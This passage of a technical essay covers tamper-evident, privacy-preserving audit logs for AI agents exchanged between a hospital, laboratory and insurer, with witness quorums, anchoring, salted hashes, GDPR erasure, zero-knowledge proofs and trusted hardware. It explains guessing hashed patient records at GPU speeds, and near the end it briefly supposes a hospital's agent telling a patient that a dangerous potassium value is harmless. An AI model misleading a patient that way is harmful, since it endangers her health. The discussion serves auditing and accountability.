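The quorum is useful even if more witnesses cheat than expected. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, any two conflicting checkpoints share at least three signers, so the signatures show who cheated. Blockchain systems use the same idea. *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) describes protocols that need 2f + 1 signatures, or five when f is 2, and treat two conflicting sets of signatures as evidence against anyone who signed both. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (2026) tested this kind of quorum on an audit log copied to every member of a swarm. In 50 trials at each swarm size, every honest member detected the double signing,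 and no conflicting record entered the log. The formula guarantees that result when few enough members cheat, so the test mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly.

### Publishing the root

The laboratory could also anchor its roots, which means publishing them where everyone can see them and nobody can rewrite them. Agent Flight Recorder anchors to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

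It groups records into batches called epochs, of 100 records in the standard set-up, and computes a Merkle root M(t) for each epoch t. It then links each epoch to the one before:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1)).

Only R(t) and a pointer to the previous root go onto the blockchain. The laboratory's 1,200 records would need 12 anchors. Record 760 is in the eighth epoch, so the hospital and the auditor would both look up the eighth anchor. That anchor can match the version with the withdrawal or the version with the temperature reading, but not both. If the laboratory publishes a second anchor for the same epoch, the first one counts, and the second is evidence of misconduct.

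Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial records at ten different positions. A hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last record because no record came after it. Adding Merkle roots caught all the edits and deletions. Neither method caught any of the ten forks, in which the log split into two versions that were each valid on their own. With anchoring, the system caught all ten forks.

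Anchoring would also be cheap on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, at about $2.30 for 100,000 records, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These fees are projected from the computation each anchor used on a test network. At the lower price, the laboratory's 12 anchors would cost about three cents. Smaller epochs cost more but leave less time to rewrite recent records. At one record per second, an epoch of 100 records takes 100 seconds to fill, and the laboratory can change those records until the anchor is published.

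The laboratory might exploit this by delaying the eighth anchor until it had decided which version suited it better, so someone has to watch for late anchors. Someone also has to keep the records themselves, because a root on a blockchain can't be used to recover a lost laboratory result. The anchors also can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder, even if it happened in the middle of an epoch.

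Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that anchoring lets organisations check each other's records without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. This is true of the blockchain, but the organisations still have to agree on which account belongs to the laboratory. Otherwise, the laboratory could publish one version of a record for the hospital from one account and a different version for the auditor from another, and both would look valid. They recommend that operators publish their account details separately, for example in a signed statement, and acknowledge that the parties need an arrangement for access to the records.

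The hospital, the laboratory and the insurer can name their witnesses in the contracts they already have with each other, so a group of witnesses is probably the simpler choice for them. Anchoring makes more sense for agents whose organisations have never dealt with each other, although Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test it against witnesses or timestamping services.

### When two logs disagree

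Even if everyone sees the same version of each log, the hospital's log and the laboratory's log can contradict each other. Here is what a verifier could conclude about a single order:

| What the verifier finds | Possible explanations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs have the order and the hashes match | An honest exchange, or collusion | Neither side can later deny the content |
| Both have it but the hashes differ | One side changed the content, or their programs encoded the same data differently | Compare the original bytes before blaming anyone |
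| Only the hospital has it, with the laboratory's acknowledgement | The laboratory lost or hid its record | The acknowledgement binds the laboratory anyway |
| Only the hospital has it, without an acknowledgement | The order got lost, the laboratory kept silent, or the hospital never sent it | Suspicion only, and the hospital can send the order again |
| Only the laboratory has it, with the hospital's signature | The hospital lost or hid its record | The signature binds the hospital anyway |
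| Only the laboratory has it, without the hospital's signature | The hospital sent an unsigned order, or the laboratory invented one | The record is no evidence against the hospital |
| The content matches but the times differ slightly | Inaccurate clocks | Treat the records as a match |
| The laboratory's time of receipt is long before the hospital's time of sending | A badly wrong clock, or a false time | Ignore both clocks and use other evidence of the order of events |

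If the hashes differ because one side changed the content, the original signature usually shows which side did. Suppose the hospital's log contains an order for a potassium test, but the laboratory's contains an order for potassium and sodium. The laboratory should still have the signed message it received. If the hospital's signature matches only the order for potassium, the laboratory added the sodium test. If it matches the longer order, the hospital changed its own record afterwards.

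Differences in encoding are more innocent, but they change the hash just as much. One program writes a potassium value as 4.1 and another as 4.10. An accented letter in a patient's name can be stored as one character or as a plain letter followed by an accent. Alshammari and Bahsi deal with part of this problem by standardising records before hashing them. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format with fixed rules for numbers and field order instead of JSON, the text format that most such systems use.

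It's safer still for the receiver to hash the exact bytes that arrived, before its own software converts them. Both sides' hashes then match even if their databases store the data differently. To confirm that glucose values of 5.5 mmol/L and 99 mg/dL are the same measurement, the verifier needs the actual values and someone who knows how to convert them, because no encoding rule can show that they match.

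If two organisations' clocks may each be wrong by up to a minute, timestamps less than two minutes apart don't show which event came first. Hashes and signatures in the entries often show the order instead. For example, if the laboratory's "received" entry contains the hospital's signature on the order, the hospital must have signed the order before the laboratory wrote the entry, whatever their clocks showed.

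Ordering events that don't refer to each other requires an outside source of time. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the hospital filed its claim before or after the laboratory withdrew the result. Witnesses may have countersigned a checkpoint of the laboratory's log that included the withdrawal before they countersigned any checkpoint of the hospital's log that included the claim. That would be a reason to ask what the hospital knew, but it wouldn't prove that the withdrawal came first, because a countersignature shows only that a record existed by a certain time. The hospital could have filed the claim earlier and logged it late. The insurer's own record of when the claim arrived could rule that out.

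### The same word with two meanings

Records can also match exactly and still mislead. Suppose the hospital's log and the insurer's log both describe the potassium test as "authorised". The hospital means that the insurer agreed to pay, while the insurer means only that a doctor approved the order. Both records are valid and both signers were honest, but the hospital expects a payment that the insurer never promised.

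"Delivered" is just as ambiguous. The laboratory might count a result as delivered when the hospital's server accepts it, while the hospital counts it only when a doctor has opened the file. If the result sat unread for two days, they will disagree about whether the laboratory delivered it on time. Paper mail has the same problem. Even and colleagues point out that the receipt for a certified letter shows that the recipient got some letter, but not what was in it. An acknowledgement that includes a hash identifies the contents, but doesn't show that anyone read them.

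The organisations may also apply different versions of the same policy. Suppose version 2 requires a doctor's confirmation for any test over $100, and version 3 lowers the limit to $50. The hospital's agent orders an $80 test without confirmation under version 2 and records that the order passed the policy check. The insurer's agent applies version 3 and records that it failed. Agent Flight Recorder includes the policy version in every record, so a verifier could see why the results differ, but not which version should have applied.

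Signatures can't settle these disputes because they cover the bytes of a record, not the meaning of "authorised". They show that the hospital and the insurer both used the word, which neither denies. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a similar limit as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. In their example, users of a shared storage system may choose how much space to contribute. If the rules allow them to contribute none, PeerReview can't detect a user who does so as faulty, even though this defeats the purpose of the system.

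The practical remedy is for the hospital and the laboratory to agree on narrower terms before any dispute. They could replace "delivered" with separate entries for "accepted by server" and "opened by doctor", and include a hash of the agreed definitions in each record. A verifier could then confirm that both sides used the same definitions. Their contract would also have to specify which policy version applies when the rules change between an order and a claim. They could choose, for example, the version in force when the hospital placed the order.

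## What signed evidence still reveals

Acknowledgements, sequence numbers and checkpoints make the evidence more complete, but they also reveal more to the other organisations. The fifth premise is that signed evidence reveals less than the logs would, but enough for the audit. The claim that it reveals less usually rests on using hashes in place of content. This seems safe because nobody can run a good hash function backwards.

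Abak warns that a hash is not encryption, and that anyone can test guesses against the hash of predictable content. An attacker therefore doesn't need to reverse the hash to discover such content.

### Guessing what was hashed

The laboratory's receipt for the potassium test contains the hash of a short text that gives the unit and the value, 4.1. Suppose the insurer has the receipt but not the result. It knows the text's format and, from the claim, that the test was for potassium. It can find the result by hashing the text with every value from 1.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1. This takes only 91 hashes, and the one for 4.1 will match the receipt.

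Longer records are not much safer. Take a record that holds only a birth date and a diagnosis code. A century has about 36,500 days, and ICD-10-CM, the list of diagnosis codes used in the United States, has a little over 70,000 entries. That gives

36,500 × 70,000 ≈ 2.6 billion possible records.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, computes about 22 billion SHA-256 hashes per second in benchmarks with the password-guessing program Hashcat. At that rate, it could try every possible record in about an eighth of a second. An ordinary processor computing 10 million hashes per second would need about four minutes.

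The insurer would probably be even faster, because it already knows its customers' birth dates and would have to try only the diagnosis codes. It could also store all 2.6 billion hashes on a laptop, since they take up about 82 gigabytes, and then look up any record in this format from any hospital.

A long document such as a doctor's letter has too many possible wordings to guess, but someone who already has a copy can hash it and confirm that the hospital's agent handled it.

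### Salts and keyed hashes

The usual defence is a salt, which is another name for the random number in the commitments described earlier:

H(salt ‖ record).

Websites that store passwords normally keep each salt next to its hash, where an attacker can read both. Even then, the salt makes precomputed tables of hashes useless and gives identical records different hashes. But the attacker can still guess each record separately, which takes an eighth of a second per record in the example above.

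The salt in a receipt must therefore be secret as well as random. A salt of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all for a single guess at the record would take the same graphics card about 5 × 10²⁰ years.

A keyed hash, such as the HMAC that Basu uses to sign tool receipts, can also prevent guessing, because nobody can test a guess without the secret key. But the same key is used for many records, so identical records always give the same hash. An insurer that collects a few hundred potassium receipts can therefore match the most frequent hashes to the most common results. Also, if the laboratory reveals the key so that the insurer can check one record, the insurer can then test guesses about all the others.

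| Method | Can outsiders guess the content? | Can they spot repeated content? | Does opening one record endanger the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes, with a reusable table | Yes | They are already exposed |
| Hash with a readable salt | Yes, one record at a time | No | They are already exposed |
| Hash with a secret salt for each record | No | No | No |
| Keyed hash with one key | No | Yes | Yes |

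A secret salt for each record is the best choice for receipts, although the laboratory must store every salt. It could save space by computing each salt from a master key and the record's number, but then permanently destroying one salt would require destroying the master key, and with it all the other salts.

The laboratory also can't be the only one to keep the salt. If the result would count against it in a dispute, it could claim to have lost the salt, and nobody could then connect the signed hash to any result. The hospital should therefore refuse to acknowledge a result until it has received the salt and checked the hash. After that, either organisation can open the record for the insurer or leak it.

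### What the other fields show

Salts protect only the hashed fields. Gupta's receipts leave the tool's name and the time readable, and those in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also show the agent and the model. The insurer can learn a good deal about a patient from a tool name like "oncology_referral", even if the hospital has hidden the arguments. Two potassium lookups for the same case 90 minutes apart suggest that the first value was abnormal or the sample was spoiled.

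The proofs reveal business facts too, because an inclusion proof shows a record's position in the log. Suppose the insurer receives five receipts with every test it pays for, each with its inclusion proof. The disputed result of 2 March is record 730, and a receipt from 9 March is record 940, so the laboratory logged 210 records in that week. In June, two receipts a week apart are records 3,100 and 3,240. The insurer can work out the rest:

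| | Week in March | Week in June |
|---|---|---|
| All records in the laboratory's log | 210 | 140 |
| Records for the insurer's own 14 tests | 70 | 70 |
| Records for everyone else | 140 | 70 |

The laboratory's other business has apparently halved, so the insurer now accounts for half of its work instead of a third. That would be a good time for the insurer to demand lower prices. The insurer worked this out without seeing any records about other customers, and salts would not have prevented it. The insurer could be wrong if the laboratory's agent had started to log fewer steps for other customers, but it can see that its own tests still produce five records each.

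Outsiders can make a rougher version of this estimate. Each checkpoint includes the number of records in the log, so every witness can see how fast the log grows. If the laboratory anchors each batch of 100 records to a public blockchain, as in the standard set-up of Agent Flight Recorder, anyone can see how often the anchors appear, which would be about every three days in March and every five days in June.

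The laboratory could hide its volume of business in several ways. It could publish anchors on a fixed schedule, which hides the volume from the public but not from witnesses or partners who see checkpoints. It could add dummy records so that the log grows by the same amount every day, which takes few resources and hides the volume from everyone. It could also keep a separate log for each partner, but the added risk of deception would outweigh the benefit. The laboratory could record the withdrawal of a spoiled result in the insurer's log and omit it from the hospital's, and because the logs are separate, there would be no conflicting checkpoints to prove the deception.

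Timestamps have a similar drawback. Rounding them to the nearest day would hide the repeated potassium test, but it would also remove evidence of whether the hospital filed its claim before the result existed.

Abak notes that stable identities make records easier to match during an audit but also linkable across systems and over time. If the hospital uses the same number for a patient with all its partners, the laboratory, a pharmacy and the insurer could pool their receipts and reconstruct much of that patient's treatment without seeing a name.

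Using a new patient number for each case would protect the patient better. The signed references in Alshammari and Bahsi's design already connect the order, the result and the claim, so a verifier can check one case without a permanent patient number. But it would need a permanent number to notice that two cases bill for the same test, so changing the number makes double billing harder to catch.

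The raw logs would reveal all of this and the patient's chart as well, so signed evidence with secret salts reveals less. Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs can hide some of the remaining fields. But the three organisations shouldn't assume that what remains is harmless, particularly when they negotiate prices with each other.

### When a hash is personal data

Receipts about patients may also contain personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a hash or a case number counts as personal data, whoever decides how to use it needs a legal basis and must eventually delete it.

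The leading case is EDPS v SRB, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, handled the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017 and then had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The SRB collected comments from them and passed comments on to a third party. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the names with pseudonyms, random codes that only it could link back to people.

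The Court held that pseudonymised data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, this depends largely on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The data was personal for the SRB when it collected the comments, so it still had to inform commenters about who would receive their comments, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone.

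The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, applies the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The test is whether an organisation could identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, including hiring someone else to do it. An organisation that processes data on another's behalf must treat the data as personal if it is personal for the other organisation.

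Suppose the laboratory issues a receipt with a case number and a salted hash of the result. Under the draft, the answers would probably be these:

| Who holds it | What else the holder has | Personal data for the holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The result and the salt | Yes |
| Hospital | The patient's name, the result and the salt | Yes |
| Insurer | A claim with the patient's name and the same case number | Yes, even without the salt |
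| Auditor who follows the insurer's instructions | Nothing | Yes, because it is personal for the insurer |
| Independent research institute | Nothing, and no realistic way to obtain names | Probably not |
| Witness | Only the log's root and length, not the receipt | Probably not |

If the research institute is likely to pass the receipts to someone who can identify the patients, the receipts become personal data for that transfer and, indirectly, for the institute too. A recipient who has the hospital's appointment book might be able to identify a patient from an exact time alone.

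The three organisations might also sign a contract that forbids them to identify patients from receipts. The EDPB accepts that means of identification can be ruled out if the law forbids them and people obey it, but it does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent. Contract terms can only support technical measures, so they are a poor substitute for a salt.

The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data from time to time because identification tends to get easier. It expects AI agents in particular to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, according to LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

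The law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this test into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states preferred to keep the existing definition. Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026) reports that a compromise text from September 2026 would have kept it but added that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the definition and includes an amendment on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not settled its position by then, so the Court's ruling remained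 the best guide.

### Erasing a record from a log that only grows

The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it, and in many cases when the person asks. Removing a record from an append-only log is obvious because it breaks the proofs. The EDPB addresses this conflict in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), the final version of guidelines it first adopted in April 2025.

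One organisation controls the laboratory's own log, so it isn't a blockchain in the EDPB's sense, but much of the EDPB's reasoning still applies. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for non-compliance. It generally advises against putting personal data on a blockchain. Where an organisation must do so, the EDPB suggests storing only a commitment or a hash made with a secret key or salt, and keeping the data elsewhere. It considers plain hashes generally insufficient on a public blockchain. It also classes a salted hash as personal data, which makes sense at least for the laboratory, which holds both the result and the salt.

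Designers of such logs have a standard reply to the problem of erasure, which is to delete the content and the salt and leave the hash. In a Merkle tree, this works neatly. Take the seven-record tree from the start, and suppose the patient in record 3 asks for erasure:

1. The laboratory deletes the result and its salt.
2. It deletes the receipt too, with its time, tool name and case number.
3. It keeps L3, the hash of the deleted receipt.

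The inclusion proof for record 2 still works after record 3 is deleted, because it uses L3 and not record 3 itself. The root, checkpoints and witnesses' signatures all stay the same. But in the simple hash chain described earlier, each step hashes the whole record, so once record 3 is gone, nobody can recompute h(3) and check that it follows from h(2). PeerReview's chain avoids part of this problem by hashing the content separately, so the laboratory could delete the content and keep its hash.

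The EDPB accepts that once the salt is gone, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, provided that the salt was strong and never leaked and that nobody has broken the hash function. But if the laboratory used plain hashes, deleting the result achieves almost nothing, because anyone with the receipt can still recover it in 91 guesses.

Copies held by other organisations are a bigger obstacle to erasure. Deleting the laboratory's copy doesn't remove the result and salt that the hospital needed to check the receipt, or any evidence bundle the insurer has. The EDPB says that erasure has to be effective and may have to extend to copies held by others, so the organisations need an agreed way to pass on requests and confirm deletions. They can't remove anything from a public blockchain, which is a good reason to publish only the root of a whole batch of records there and never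 a receipt.

Many designs also stop after the first step and keep the receipt, so the case number and the time remain readable and the insurer can still match them to a named patient. The EDPB applies retention limits to identifiers as well as content. It also applies them to public keys, and the transactions signed with them, if the keys identify people. An agent's key normally identifies a company, but a key that a doctor uses to approve orders could identify the doctor.

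Another weakness appears only with time. A hash that stays in the log for decades might outlast the security of its hash function. The EDPB's answer is a perfectly hiding commitment, which reveals nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. A common version is

C = gᵐ · hʳ,

where m is the result written as a number, r is a secret random number, and g and h are fixed public elements of a suitable mathematical group. For every other possible result there is some value of r that gives the same C, so once the laboratory deletes m and r, C fits every result equally well. The price is that C is weaker evidence. Anyone who can work out what power of g equals h can find such an r and claim that C stood for a different result all along. Elliptic-curve signatures depend on the same kind of problem being hard. A laboratory that expects mathematicians to make progress on it would be choosing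 between the patient's privacy and the insurer's proof.

Even the EDPB does not seem fully convinced that deletion solves the problem. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, it says that erasure is technically demanding and often difficult when a blockchain contains hashed data, and it advises storing such data off-chain.

Successful erasure also destroys the evidence. The EDPB acknowledges that what remains loses its meaning and serves only to verify the other records. If the laboratory erases the potassium result in April and the insurer contests the claim in June, L3 shows that some record existed, but nobody can tell what it was. A dishonest laboratory could therefore invent a result, collect the payment, and then delete the salt, claiming that the patient had asked for erasure.

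The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation needs for legal claims, so the organisations could agree to keep results, salts and receipts until the deadline for contesting a claim has passed, or longer if a law requires them to keep logs. They could then delete all copies at once. Each deletion should leave a signed entry with the record's number and the reason, but nothing about the patient. If the laboratory deleted a record early, the insurer would at least know when and what reason it gave.

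## Proving facts about an agent without showing the log

The evidence also has to reveal enough for the audit, and an auditor can answer almost none of their questions from a salted hash. They can't tell from it whether a test was for the right patient or whether its price was within the agreed limit. To show this, the hospital or the laboratory has to reveal some records or prove something about the ones it keeps hidden.

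### Opening selected records

The simplest method is to hand the auditor a whole record, with its salt and an inclusion proof.

With field-by-field disclosure, the laboratory can open just part of a record. It hashes each field separately with its own salt and signs the list of hashes. For record 730, it might show the insurer three fields out of six:

```
case       88                  shown, with its salt
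test       potassium           shown, with its salt
time       2 March, 10:14      shown, with its salt
value      hash only
analyst    hash only
status     hash only
```

The insurer can confirm that the laboratory recorded a potassium result for case 88 without learning the value. But if the hidden status is "withdrawn", the three visible fields are accurate but misleading. The organisations should therefore agree on which fields a signer must always show.

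Two existing formats, SD-JWT and BBS+, could do this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests using them to show that some legitimate person authorised an action without revealing who. SD-JWT works much like the example above. Its signature is the same each time, so two recipients can tell they hold the same record. BBS+ avoids this by letting the holder make a fresh proof for each recipient.

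An auditor who has no particular record in mind can open a random sample. Suppose 12 of the laboratory's 1,200 records break a rule, and the auditor opens 100. The first of the 12 is among the 1,100 unopened records with probability 1,100/1,200, the second is then among the rest with probability 1,099/1,199, and so on. The chance of missing all 12 is

(1,100/1,200) × (1,099/1,199) × … × (1,089/1,189) ≈ 0.35,

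so the auditor finds at least one violation about 65% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes 264 records. If there is only one violation, a sample of 100 finds it just 8% of the time. Sampling is therefore good for detecting a habit of breaking rules and poor for finding a single false result.

The laboratory must not know which records the auditor will choose until witnesses have countersigned the checkpoint, or it could alter those records first. If the laboratory can't open a chosen record, the auditor should count that as a violation unless a signed entry shows a permitted deletion. Otherwise the laboratory could hide violations by losing only 12 salts. The sample will also include records of other customers' patients, so an outside auditor should inspect it rather than the insurer.

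### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prover shows that it knows secret data w that, together with public data x, satisfies a given rule. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of proving a false one, and the verifier learns nothing about w beyond what the statement implies.

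One rule that the hospital could prove is "no claim was sent without a matching laboratory result". The public data would be the root and length of the hospital's log and the laboratory's public key. The secret data would be the records and their salts. The hospital would prove that:

1. the secret records hash to the public root; and
2. for every record i that is a claim, there is an earlier record j that is a result, carries the laboratory's valid signature, and has the hash that record i cites.

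The verifier would learn that the rule held for the whole log, but not which patients or tests were involved.

Limits on numbers are easier to prove. Suppose the laboratory wants to show that its price v is at most $40 without revealing v. It publishes a commitment C = gᵛ · hʳ, the perfectly hiding kind described earlier. Anyone can compute g⁴⁰ / C, which is a commitment to 40 − v. The laboratory proves that v and 40 − v are both whole numbers between 0 and a large maximum such as 2³² − 1. If the price were $45, 40 − v would be −5, which is outside the range, so the proof would fail.

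In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system like this and used it to show that a trading agent's order was within a client's limit. One range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. A price limit needs two range proofs, so it probably takes somewhat more time and data than the paper's main figures, but still very little.

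These proofs cover only the committed data. The laboratory could commit to an invented potassium value, just as it could sign a receipt for one, and the hospital's proof would still verify. Gopalakrishna writes that such a proof binds a statement to a committed value, "never to the system of record".

How long a proof takes depends heavily on the statement being proved. Zhou estimates how long it takes to compare an agent's output with a repeat run. *ShadowPath* (2026) reports times for proving a credential's status on a phone, and *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) measures a general-purpose proof system on a workstation.

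| What the prover shows | Time to create the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A number is within a range | 6.2 milliseconds | Gopalakrishna |
| An agent's output is close enough to a repeat run | 174 to 750 milliseconds | Zhou |
| A credential's status | Over 1 second on all ten phones, under 10 on nine | *ShadowPath* |
| One update to an agent's identity | 39 seconds on average | *Internalising the Identity Primitive* |
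| A 13-billion-parameter language model ran correctly | About 15 minutes | Earlier work cited by Gopalakrishna |

General-purpose systems accept ordinary programs, which makes rules easier to write. But the auditor must trust the compiler that translates the program. If the compiler is faulty, a valid proof could be about a different program from the one the auditor read. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) addresses this danger.

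Proving a rule for all 1,200 records would be much harder than proving a price limit. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, tried something similar on a small scale, with a system that proves to an outside auditor how many messages of each type two agents exchanged. The time to create a proof grew faster than the number of messages, and they settled on eight messages of at most 64 bytes each. They report an overhead below 4.14%, but attribute it to creating proofs in one passage and to checking them in another. The auditor also receives an unsalted hash of every message, so it could guess short, predictable messages just as the insurer could guess the potassium value.

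Jing and Qi's proofs also need a trusted setup, a one-time step that generates the keys for creating and checking proofs. Anyone who keeps the secret random numbers from this step can forge proofs of false statements. If several parties run the setup together, it is safe as long as at least one of them destroys its share. If the hospital, the laboratory and the insurer all take part, each can make the setup safe by destroying its own share. Gopalakrishna's range proofs need no trusted setup.

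Zhou's proofs have a different drawback in a dispute, because only the auditor named in advance can check them. By design, nobody else can tell a real proof from one the auditor made up, so the insurer couldn't use one to convince a court. This rules the proofs out as evidence between organisations.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) recommends full zero-knowledge auditing for on-demand audits, where its overhead is easiest to justify. It treats the proofs as evidence for an auditor, who still decides on compliance.

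### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware avoids much of this mathematics but requires trust in a chip maker. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that runs a program isolated from the computer's owner. The processor can also sign a report containing a hash of the program, a form of remote attestation. The hospital could run an agreed checking program in a TEE, let it read the whole log, and give the insurer only the answer and the signed report.

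According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), an outsider in such a case could confirm that the TEE loaded the approved model, instructions and scoring rules, that it evaluated the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a TEE to run safety tests while hiding the model from the auditor and the test data from the developer. The insurer could test the hospital's agent on secret cases in the same way.

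A hardware report is stronger evidence than one from the laboratory's own software, but attackers have extracted keys from TEEs. The report also doesn't show where the program's input came from. Gopalakrishna addresses this with an encrypted connection from the original database directly into the TEE, so that the computer's owner can't alter the data on the way. This doesn't help if the laboratory owns the database. Gopalakrishna also links the hardware report to a zero-knowledge proof so that nobody can swap either one, but tested this only with a mock-up of the hardware.

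The extra computing overhead is modest. Morrison puts it at 10% in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, though she works for a company that sells such a system.

### Proofs of web traffic

Many agents send their questions to a language model on another company's servers, and the laboratory can't put those servers in a TEE. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to authenticate such an agent's output without trusting the host, the organisation whose computer runs the agent.

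In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the kind of proof required for each. The agent's identifier is a hash of this document. To authenticate an output, the verifier checks the proof for each step and confirms that the steps fit together, so the result is only as strong as the weakest proof.

For calls to an outside model, VET uses web proofs:

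1. The laboratory opens an encrypted connection to the model provider together with a notary. The two run the encryption jointly, so neither can complete the session alone.
2. Only the laboratory can read the messages.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The laboratory shows the insurer selected parts, hiding its password for the service, for example. The insurer checks them against the notary's signature.

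The model provider doesn't have to change anything. This is a big advantage over *Notarized Agents*, where the outside service has to issue receipts itself. But if the laboratory hides too much of its request, the insurer can't tell whether the laboratory told the model what to answer.

A TEE proxy is faster. It forwards the messages from inside a TEE and signs what it saw, but the TEE has to handle the messages unencrypted. Grigor and colleagues measured both methods on short messages:

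| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

Grigor and colleagues describe web proofs as typically taking less than three times as long as a direct call. This is true of the first message, but by the 32nd only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still below three times. The agent resends the whole conversation with each message, so the notary has more to process each time. Summarising older messages would help. Even six seconds is acceptable for a laboratory result, and for the trading agent they built as a demonstration.

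VET assumes that the notary and the model provider are honest. It also can't stop the host from withholding outputs or presenting an old proof as new. For example, the laboratory could ask its agent ten times whether a doubtful sample was usable and submit only the answer it liked, with a valid proof.

### Sealed court orders and joint totals

The closest earlier design to federated verifiability comes from the US courts. Judges can order technology companies to give the police data about a suspect, and they often seal these orders, so the public can't tell whether the police asked for more than a judge allowed. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, proposed a public ledger that works as follows:

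1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to their request, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the order and can check it against the commitment.

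The police can also prove that their request matches one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which. The hospital could use the same kind of proof to show that a claim matches one of the last 1,000 laboratory results. The insurer has every claim it received, so it could require a proof for each one instead of a proof about the hospital's whole log. In Frankle and colleagues' tests, these proofs were 287 bytes long and took up to a couple of minutes to create and about a third of a second to check. However, hiding which result a claim relies on would let the hospital use one result for two claims. To prevent this, each proof would need a one-time tag derived from the result, so that two claims using the same result would have the same tag.

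Frankle and colleagues also let judges publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without revealing any one judge's figure. The method is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from their combined data while keeping the data secret from each other. Suppose three laboratories withdrew 4, 0 and 7 results last year, and a regulator wants only the total. Each laboratory splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it if you keep only the last two digits:

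| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 61 | 18 | 25 | 04 |
| Laboratory B | 33 | 90 | 77 | 00 |
| Laboratory C | 52 | 09 | 46 | 07 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 46 | 17 | 48 | 11 |

Each server receives one column and publishes only that column's sum. The three sums give the total, 11, but recovering any laboratory's number would require all three servers to combine their columns.

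In the court design, twelve regional appeals courts act as the servers. They could add up figures from 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds, not counting the time to collect the shares. When judges computed the total directly with each other, 300 of them needed nearly eight minutes. Counting how many judges exceeded a threshold took tens of minutes even with the appeals courts. These times come from simulations on one computer. MIT News reported in 2018 that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

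The design assumes that judges report their own figures truthfully. That is reasonable for judges, but a poor assumption for laboratories, which might prefer to report no withdrawals. Each laboratory would also have to prove that its figure matched its committed log. Even then, the insurer could learn nothing about one disputed claim from a total.

Frankle and colleagues also acknowledge that the police and a company could collude and post nothing. They leave this to the judge at a later trial, who should not overlook missing records when prosecutors present the data. The insurer can likewise object to missing records when the hospital asks for payment.

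### When someone has to read the log

All these methods need a rule precise enough for a program to check. Suppose the hospital's agent tells a patient that a dangerously high potassium value is nothing to worry about. Whether it misled her depends on what she asked, what the agent knew, and what else it told her. Gopalakrishna notes that such judgements can't be reduced to arithmetic, so the second half of the fifth premise fails for them. Signed evidence can still guarantee that anyone who reads the conversation sees the original version.

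The hospital could allow this in several ways, each of which gives up some of the privacy it gained:

| Arrangement | Who reads the log | What privacy the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential inspector | A language model in a TEE | A limited number of short answers |
| Secure room | Human reviewers on the hospital's premises | Everything they read, although they can't take copies |
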